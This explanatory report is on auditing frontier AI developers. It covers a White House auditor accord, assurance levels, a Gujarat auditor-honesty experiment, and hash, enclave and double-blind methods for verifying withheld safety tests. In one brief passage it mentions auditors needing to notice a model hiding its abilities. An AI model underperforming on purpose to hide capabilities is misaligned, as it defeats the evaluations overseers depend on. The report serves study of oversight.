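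SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many of the people who run dangerous-capability tests. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protection before it passed, so it would not cover a freelance biologist who graded the model's answers and noticed the discrepancy. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although New York's general labour law protects workers who report lawbreaking.

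SB 53 does not protect an employee who gives the unredacted report to a newspaper. Employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, though he may share them with the legislature, the governor or other authorities. From January 2027 he must also produce an annual, anonymised account that combines these reports. Readers may then learn that employees at AI companies have reported violations, but not which companies' documents are in question.

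## External auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, promising to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Illinois will not require audits of AI developers until 2028. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), so the accord covers models that companies are training and selling now.

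### The terms and the dates

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord. The White House's December statement names SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, in place of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU's code of practice, are not listed as signatories.

The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of protection:

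1. *Internal controls* monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An independent external auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls are working.
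4. *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The external auditor therefore audits the company's controls, not the accuracy of its model reports. In the invented extract from a model report, the company left out a worrying score of 62%. If the company's filters and monitors worked as intended, an auditor could truthfully confirm that they did without comparing the published results with the full ones.

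The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

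Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards for the auditor to check it against. It would be harmless for the auditor to spend January learning how the company works, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work.

The accord settles one of the three things an outside reader would most want to know, which is that the auditor reports to the board committee. Published accounts of the accord describe no terms on the other two:

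- *What the auditor may see.* The auditor has no stated right to any document, model or interview. Each company can decide this in its contract with the auditor.
- *What the public gets.* No company has to publish its auditor's report, a summary of it or even the auditor's name.

The government does not automatically receive the report either, and its own testing centre, CAISSI, has no role in the four layers. A company could keep all its promises while the public learned only that it had hired an auditor. The Illinois law has much stricter requirements for both access and publication.

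### What an audit opinion tells a reader

An audit opinion is a stricter kind of attestation because the auditor examines confidential records against a stated standard and publishes a short conclusion on whether they meet it.

The best-known example is the opinion on a company's annual accounts. Investors do not see the invoices and bank records behind it, but they know which accounting rules the auditor applied and which accounts and dates the opinion covers. They also know that the auditor sought "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material errors. A cheaper review gives only "limited assurance" and usually concludes that the reviewer noticed nothing wrong.

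An auditor's opinion is of little use without these details. For example, an AI company might announce that, in its auditor's opinion, "the company's safety controls operated effectively in 2027".

Readers cannot tell what "effectively" means without the *standard*. Under the accord, each company writes its own minimum standards, so one could easily require staff to examine every alert from its monitors within a day while another requires only that a procedure for examining alerts exists. The first company would fail its audit if staff examined 97% of alerts in time, and the second would pass even if they examined 40%.

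Without the *scope*, they cannot tell which models the auditor looked at. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part of a company leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. A company may have research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit could find the public product well controlled and miss a more dangerous internal one. The finding could also go out of date when the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Tight controls on the public service do little to help if a thief can copy the model weights from a poorly secured research server.

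Without the *level of confidence*, readers of the opinion do not know how thoroughly the auditor checked, because the wording could be the same whether the auditor examined 20 records or 300. If the auditor checks 20 randomly chosen records out of many thousands and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the auditor checks 300 and finds none, that upper limit falls to 1%.

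### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, eight months before the accord, proposes a scale for this third detail. Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI wrote it with more than 40 co-authors. Some of them work for organisations that test AI companies or sell assurance, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, so they have an interest in more audits taking place.

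The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The higher the level, the less the auditor takes on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Main methods | What deception it can exclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with filters on or off; chains of thought; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities, brief red-teaming, interviews with key staff | None | $300,000 to $600,000 |
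| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety documents; past incidents | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments | Cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Several million dollars a year |
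| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with short-notice inspections of buildings | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, several separate audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception by a determined company, including small hidden jobs | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. Even so, the estimated amounts are small for a leading developer, so cost is not a strong reason to stop at the lowest level.

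An AAL-1 auditor mostly believes what the company tells it. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call this an audit, but includes it because it is better than the company checking itself. METR's pilot review of Anthropic probably belongs near this level, since it relied on a checklist of written answers and one staff interview.

At AAL-2 the auditor draws its conclusions mainly from evidence it has gathered itself. It checks most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough. It also compares statistical "signatures" of the model it tested and the model on sale to confirm that the two models are the same. An audit at this level can expose sloppy work and a gap between written policy and what staff do. The auditor still has to assume that the samples it examined are representative and that nobody is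 actively deceiving it.

AAL-3 removes most of that second assumption. Auditors can examine anything, but they must still trust their monitoring equipment, and readers must trust that at least one auditor is honest and competent. When the stakes are very high, AAL-3 is not enough for someone who thinks the company would exploit every opportunity to cheat, and AAL-4 is meant for that case. The idea comes from arms control, and the paper suggests AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. Governments would probably have to take part because some of the evidence would be secret.

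The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Its near-term goal is AAL-2 for the most advanced companies, for example those that have produced a system within three months of the best during the past year, which would surely include Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper projected that AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

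The accord's wording would allow an audit at any of these levels, or a weaker one. Its timetable also means there will probably be little to discuss at the first committee meetings. An auditor that starts on 31 December has a month before the target meeting date, which is enough time for a short AAL-1 audit but not an AAL-2 audit.

### One claim at each level

A developer might report that its model gave dangerous help in 1% of 2,000 attempts to misuse it, and add that "safeguards were active in all tests".

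The statement about safeguards could be false by accident, if staff forgot to switch on a filter for 100 of the runs. It could also be deceptive, if the filter crashed in another 300 runs, the model gave dangerous help in many of them, and the company deleted the records so that the statement would be true of the remaining 2,000 runs.

At AAL-1, the auditor has the company's written assurance that the filter was on, and can switch the filter on and off to see what difference it makes. The auditor could conclude that the filter works when it is on, and that it found no sign the filter was off during the company's tests. But it has learned very little about the 2,000 runs, and would probably miss both the accident and the deception.

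At AAL-2, the auditor could pick 60 of the 2,000 logs at random. If the filter had been off in 100 runs, all 60 logs would look fine only about 4% of the time. So if they all look fine, the auditor can be fairly confident that the filter was on in at least 95% of the runs, but not that it was on in all of them. With every log, the auditor could check them all by computer. It could also repeat some of the tests. But it would be relying on the company's list of runs, which omits the 300 deleted ones.

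An AAL-3 auditor watches the company's testing as it happens and can read what staff write to each other about safety. It would probably find out about 300 crashed runs, because someone is likely to have complained about them. The computing records might not reveal them. According to the paper, those records should reveal major secret training runs at this level, but a few hundred tests use far less computing power. The auditor could conclude that it had followed the tests throughout and found none missing from the logs, provided nobody had tampered with its monitoring.

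At AAL-4, tamper-evident logs would show whether anyone had deleted a record, and the auditor could account for even small jobs on the company's computers. The auditor could then confirm the word "all" even for readers who suspect the company of cheating. Some doubt would remain, because the company might have found a way to cheat that nobody else had thought of. AAL-4 was infeasible when the paper appeared.

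A press officer could summarise all four opinions as "independent auditors confirmed our safeguards claim". None of them would establish whether 1% is low enough.

### Publication, independence and secrecy

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a standard structure for every audit report, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. Everyone else could get a summary or a redacted version. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if one stopped being true, for instance because the company had changed the model.

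The company could correct factual errors before publication but should not have undue influence on the conclusions. It could also fix problems the auditor found. This is good for safety, but the company may then have been in a much worse state when the auditor arrived than a favourable report suggests. Readers would also need to see the original findings. METR made this possible for Opus 4.6 by publishing both versions of its review.

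The proposal best addresses one of the five questions, whether the tests were run as described, because an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of them. The auditor may also choose its own criteria, which helps it judge whether the results support the company's conclusion. The paper recommends that audit procedures be transparent and reproducible where feasible, but outsiders without access to the same systems could seldom repeat them.

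The proposal does less to check whether the public version is faithful to the full one. It recommends structured comparisons of public and private documents, which would reveal the missing 62%, but lists them among the safeguards for the highest levels. There is no obvious reason to wait for those levels, since a small team at METR compared Anthropic's redacted and unredacted texts in 2025.

To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes that they disclose their financial relationships, and that people who move between auditing and industry in either direction observe a waiting period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. An AAL-2 auditor should not depend too heavily on one client, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay for the audit. There is experimental evidence from another industry that the source of payment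 matters. The paper also proposes accrediting auditors and creating an oversight body that could withdraw their accreditation. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

Companies will hesitate to give outsiders this much access, so the paper lists ways to protect their secrets:

- Auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored computers that the company supplies.
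- Only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or different auditors each see a different part.
- An AI system summarises or analyses material that is too sensitive for any auditor to read.
- Auditors who leak face lawsuits and professional sanctions.

Lawyers and accountants already use similar methods when a company considers buying a competitor and has to examine its secrets before knowing whether the sale will go ahead. The third method is newer and more doubtful, because the auditor would have to trust the AI system's summary.

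The auditor's tests should also be kept secret from the company, because a company that can watch them can prepare its models to pass next time. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Under a similar rule, an AI company that withheld its test logs would have to explain a qualified opinion to the public, provided it had agreed to publish the opinion.

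### Critics and the case for voluntary terms

The most detailed criticism of the accord comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might even assess controls it had helped design. Desai also asks what happens when an auditor finds a serious flaw and the company disputes it or tries to narrow the audit's scope.

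Another auditor similarly argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This concern is openly commercial, but it also matters to readers, because the cheapest and most agreeable auditor has an advantage if companies choose their own auditors and nobody can tell good work from bad.

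The critics' interests give more reason to doubt their remedy than their diagnosis, because accreditation would favour firms like Schellman that already have it. These firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they may not be able to find a new jailbreak or notice that a model is hiding its abilities. Desai accepts that audits need both kinds of expertise. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" would let a company hire only one kind of expert.

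The accord also has no penalties for missing the December deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). A company that lied about its audit might still break California's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but one that hired no auditor and said nothing about it would probably face only embarrassment.

Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and the vice president praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, in Open Magazine, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emphasised the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. That need is hard to reconcile with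 an audit whose results the public may never see.

Voluntary terms have some advantages. The companies agreed to deadlines nine weeks after they signed, while Illinois's audits are more than a year away. Nobody has much experience of auditing AI developers, so a detailed law written now could lock in a poor method. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and Mascellino notes that the accord leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later. If the first audits go well, legislators can use them as a model.

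*Frontier AI Auditing* supports part of this argument. It favours private auditors because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do the work alone, and it expects early voluntary practice to shape later rules. But it warns that if only some companies accept rigorous audits, they bear the costs while their less careful competitors do not. All six signatories have accepted an audit of some kind, which avoids the simplest form of this problem. However, the audits could still differ greatly in rigour, because a signatory can comply with the accord by paying for either three weeks of inspection or a year of close inspection.

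## An experiment on whether paid auditors tell the truth

The companies that signed the accord will hire their own auditors, as companies do in most industries. Outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained, so it is hard to tell whether this arrangement makes auditors less honest. Pollution audits are an exception because a second team can measure the same factory's pollution again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that did this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

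### The old system

From 1996, Gujarat required certain highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

The rules looked fairly strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

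Yet the factories, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. This fits the warning in Federal News Network that careless auditors undercut careful ones.

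### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reforms had four parts:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. *Central payment.* A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. This covered the cost of a typical audit and left a small profit.
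3. *Re-measurement.* Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
4. *Accuracy pay.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

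| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to re-measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors therefore passed roughly 65% of the readings that actually broke the limit. Under the reformed system they passed about 14%. (Both rates assume that the auditors' errors all favoured the factory.)

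Under the old system, auditors reported that airborne dust was within the limit at 93% of factories, when the true figure was 41%. They put 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where re-measurement found only 19%. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that band, because it meets the limit without looking suspiciously clean.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms reported more violations under the reformed system, so the reforms did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. When the researchers also accounted for re-measured pollution, the difference within firms was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

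### Cleaner factories, but only the worst ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, a research network to which all four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

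Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three points, which could also be chance. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

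The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. Still, the evidence that auditors became more honest is much stronger than the evidence about how much pollution fell.

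An honest audit probably changed a factory's behaviour only when the regulator was likely to punish what the audit revealed. The same may be true of AI companies, and few of the people who read an attestation can impose a penalty.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, or whether changing only who pays the auditor would have been enough.

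There is some weaker evidence on two parts of the reform, accuracy pay and re-measurement. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. But the researchers introduced this pay for the whole group at once, so another change at the start of the year could explain the rise. Audit firms also seem to have reported more accurately under the old system soon after one of the factories they audited under that system was re-measured.

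Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If a central fund paid but the factory still chose the auditor, the factory could look for a lenient one. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could pocket the extra money or hand some of it back to the factory. This economic reasoning is persuasive, but it is not a result of the experiment.

The reforms also did not reach factories that avoided audits. Around three in ten factories submitted no report each year, under either system, and the researchers suspect that some of these were especially dirty. Making auditors more honest does little good if a company can refuse an audit or withdraw from one without disclosing it.

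The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors and the people who check them might learn to collude over a longer period. The results nevertheless convinced Gujarat's regulator to change its system. J-PAL reports that in 2015 the regulator introduced software across the state that assigns auditors at random, and that factories pay a fixed fee.

### Where AI differs from pollution

The researchers could catch false reports because a pollution reading has a right answer. Some claims in a model report do too. If two reviewers with the full version of the invented extract and its test logs disagreed about the ten-try score or the number of refusals, one of them would be wrong.

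The extract's conclusion, that the model would not give a novice meaningful help, is harder to check. Two honest experts could read the same logs and disagree, and no measurement could show which of them was right. An AI auditor's pay could therefore depend on accuracy only for claims that a measurement can check. Paying reviewers to agree with each other would do harm if it taught them to give the conventional answer.

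Carbon offsets are closer to AI in this respect, because their auditors have to judge how much carbon would have entered the atmosphere if a project had never existed. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) describes research on 95 projects that auditors approved even though the projects overstated their credits. The climate news outlet Drilled quotes the researchers partly blaming a system in which sellers choose and pay the auditor, and sellers, buyers and registries all gain from more credits.

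Verra, the registry concerned, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers picked projects they already knew to be faulty, out of 2,485. The objection is fair. The study shows that auditors can miss serious faults, but not how often. It also does not compare them with auditors chosen and paid by a third party, so it is much weaker evidence about the effect of payment than the Gujarat experiment.

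Several practical differences also matter:

- *Speed.* A factory changes little in ten days, but a company may have replaced its model by then. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The company would have to keep the exact version and its test logs for the second reviewer.
- *Numbers.* Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, so a random draw might pick an unqualified one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's affairs, which would suit AI.
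- *Access.* METR takes no money from AI companies but still depends on their goodwill. A central fund would not remove that pressure. Taking away the company's power to dismiss its reviewer, as random assignment did in Gujarat, would remove much more of it.

### How much an attestation should change a reader's mind

Suppose a company withholds part of a report. A reviewer reads that part and issues a clean statement, meaning one that says it does not contradict the published claim. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this should reassure a reader. It needs three numbers, which are invented here:

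- Before the statement, the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the withheld part contradicts the claim.
- If it does not contradict the claim, the reviewer issues a clean statement 95% of the time. (Some reviewers are overcautious.)
- If it does contradict the claim, the reviewer still issues one 20% of the time, through carelessness, pressure or dishonesty. This is the reviewer's error rate.

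Now imagine 1,000 such reports. The withheld part contradicts the claim in 100 of them, and 20 of those get a clean statement. Of the other 900, 855 get one. That makes 875 clean statements, of which 20 are wrong, so the chance of a contradiction has fallen from 10% to about 2.3%. Bayes' rule is the same calculation with probabilities:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

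If the error rate is 80%, 80 of 935 clean statements are wrong, and the chance falls only to 8.6%. The reader learns almost nothing, even though the statement might have the same wording.

| Reviewer's error rate | Chance of a contradiction after a clean statement | Chance if the reader learns that the reviewer refused to give one |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (reformed Gujarat audits) | 1.6% | 66% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
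| 65% (old Gujarat audits) | 7.1% | 44% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |

The Gujarat rates are for single pollution readings, so they give only a sense of scale. Nobody seems to have measured the error rate of AI reviewers.

A statement that the reviewer "received details of the elicitation methods" should leave the reader's suspicion at 10%, because the reviewer would be equally likely to issue it whether or not those details contradicted the claim. The result also depends on the reader's initial suspicion. If it were 30%, it would still be about 8% after a clean statement from the reviewer with the 20% error rate.

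### Lowering the error rate

Gujarat's experience suggests that accrediting auditors, a common proposal for making AI audits more reliable, would not achieve much alone. Every auditor in Gujarat's old system had a certificate that the regulator could withdraw.

*Assignment* of reviewers stops a company from shopping around for a clean statement. Suppose a company could approach three reviewers in turn, each with a 20% error rate and independent errors, and publish the first clean statement it got. The chance of getting one for a report that doesn't deserve it would rise from 20% to 49%. A reader who saw only that statement should then put the chance of a contradiction at about 5.1%, more than twice the figure for a single reviewer.

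A public body could choose the reviewer, or draw one at random from a qualified list. None of the main AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 seems to include either option. Companies choose their own auditors under both the accord and the Illinois law. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, but relies mainly on standard contracts and disclosure to limit them.

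*Pooled fees* have more support. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No single company could then punish an assessor by withholding its fee. But the Forum is the companies' industry body, so someone else would need to control the fund to protect assessors from the industry as a whole.

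*Frontier AI Auditing* considers a pool run by a regulator, an industry levy, and payment by insurers or large customers. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper recommends none of these models because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026.

The need is greater in AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, according to the paper, auditors' independence is usually in doubt once a single client provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor paid equally by the accord's six signatories, with no other clients, would get 17% of its fees from each.

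*Spot checks* would catch both lazy and dishonest auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an oversight body have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Repeating 20% of audits may be too few, however. Inspectors would have a 96% chance of checking at least one false report from an auditor who files 15 of them a year, but only a 36% chance if the auditor files two. With so few frontier developers, inspectors could reasonably repeat the checkable parts of every audit.

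A right to publish disagreement gives the reviewer an alternative to signing a weak statement or staying silent. It also lets readers learn that the reviewer refused to sign, which can be more informative than a clean statement. If the company can suppress the refusal, readers may not know that a review took place.

METR's newer terms with Anthropic include much of this right. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes recording the company's objections in the audit record and sending disputes over redactions to arbitration. It suggests that when a company publishes only a summary of an audit, the auditor should attest that the summary is fair. Under that rule, an auditor in the invented extract who knew about the missing 62% would have to either object to the summary or attest that a misleading summary was fair.

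## Cryptographic and hardware proofs about withheld tests

Random assignment and spot checks can make a reviewer's statement more reliable, but readers still have to trust the reviewer. Three techniques let readers check part of the statement by calculation. *Hash commitments* fix a secret file in advance, *hardware attestation* uses a protected chip to sign a test score, and *zero-knowledge proofs* show mathematically that a particular model produced the score.

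### Committing to a secret test

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of digits, called its hash or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to recover a file from its fingerprint. A developer that publishes the fingerprint of a secret file therefore commits itself to that file.

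The developer in the invented extract could have done this before it tested its model:

1. It writes one file with the 150 questions, the answer key and the grading rubric. A second file contains the pass mark: "The model passes if it answers fewer than 50% of the questions correctly with ten tries at each."
2. It adds a long random value to each file and calculates the two fingerprints.
3. It publishes the fingerprints in a dated public log that it does not control.
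4. After the test, it gives a vetted reviewer both files and both random values.
5. The reviewer recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the published ones.

The model scored 62% with ten tries, so it failed. If the developer then raised the limit to 65% or counted only the first try, the second fingerprint would no longer match.

The random value prevents guessing. Without it, anyone who guessed the wording of the rule could hash all 101 versions, one for each whole-number percentage, and see which one matched. Someone who suspected that the developer had reused a known test could check by hashing that test. With a 256-bit random value, a guesser would have to try about 10^77 possibilities for each rule or test they wanted to check.

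A match proves that the file has not changed since the developer published the fingerprint, but not that its contents are true. The file could contain a wrong answer key or an invented score and still match. The developer could also commit to 20 different pass marks and reveal only the one its model met, so readers need to know how many commitments it made.

Anyone with the file can run the check, but at first only the reviewer has it. The developer could let other readers check passages it releases later by printing a separate fingerprint in place of each redacted passage. For example, after fixing a jailbreak, it could publish the passage describing the jailbreak, along with that passage's random value, and any reader could confirm that this was the original text.

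Anthropic already uses hash commitments on a large scale, but for software vulnerabilities rather than safety tests. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard at first lists only a hash for each finding the company has reported or plans to report, then reveals the details once the disclosure period ends. It listed 7,349 findings by 2 November. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, so Anthropic cannot quietly drop its mistakes. But the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash, so an outsider who wants to verify the timing needs an independent copy of the page.

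### How a chip signs a test score

A hash commitment cannot show that anyone ran the test. To show that, a developer and an auditor can use a sealed-off part of a processor called a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that even the computer's operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and that the enclave can sign a document identifying the code it is running. This signed document is a hardware attestation. Producing the signature requires a secret key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

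Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use this for AI safety tests when the auditor wants to hide the questions and the developer wants to hide the weights:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts up from publicly available software. It creates a new pair of keys and signs the public one together with a fingerprint of the software.
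3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect.
4. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where faulty or malicious code cannot interfere with the rest of the system. It releases only the overall score.
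6. It signs the score together with fingerprints of the weights, the test code and the questions, and publishes the result in a public log.

A reader can check the signature without seeing the model or the questions. If the auditor committed to the questions earlier by hashing them in the same way, the reader can also compare the two hashes to confirm that the enclave used the same questions.

The software fingerprint is only useful if readers know what the software does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) uses *reproducible builds*, so that anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same program and therefore the same fingerprint. If the software has been substituted, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the program and finding that the fingerprints differ.

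### The cost of the first prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, with 500 prompts for each. To fit the model into the enclave, they stored each weight in only 4 bits.

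| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4-bit model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and nearly 50 times as much as a GPU. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.) Most of the expense came from not using a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

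The compressed model was also noticeably worse than the original on general knowledge. In their design, an enclave compresses the model and signs fingerprints of both versions. This proves that the compressed version came from the original, but not that they behave alike, and a dangerous ability might show up only in the full version.

### Google's test with hidden questions

By 2026, enclaves could use GPUs. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had let outsiders test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. The research institute AVERI tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators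 could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

The nonprofit OpenMined wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. It ran a similar trial in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI, but used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had a real secret to protect. NIST also collaborates with OpenMined to carry out secure evaluations.

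In the 2026 tests, each side might have wanted to hide some of its code as well. But hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's inference code, for example, consists largely of standard mathematical operations from public libraries. The evaluator can then be confident that the code leaks nothing, even without knowing what it calculates.

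Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, so it is no longer much of an objection. But the pilot used a single GPU and one of Google's smaller models, which was more than a year old. Testing the largest models would require spreading them over many chips.

Running the test in an enclave, which the evaluator destroys once it has its score, prevents contamination better than a promise not to keep the questions. Some private benchmarks leak by accident, and a contract cannot undo that. The enclave offers less to public readers, because the results go to the evaluator. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's account of the score unless somebody also publishes the hardware attestation, as Schnabl and colleagues propose.

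### Trust in chip makers

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and certifies the matching public key. Someone could forge a signed score if those secrets leaked or if the manufacturer misused its certification keys. The chip's lowest software layers are also closed-source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. But these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to target a single evaluation.

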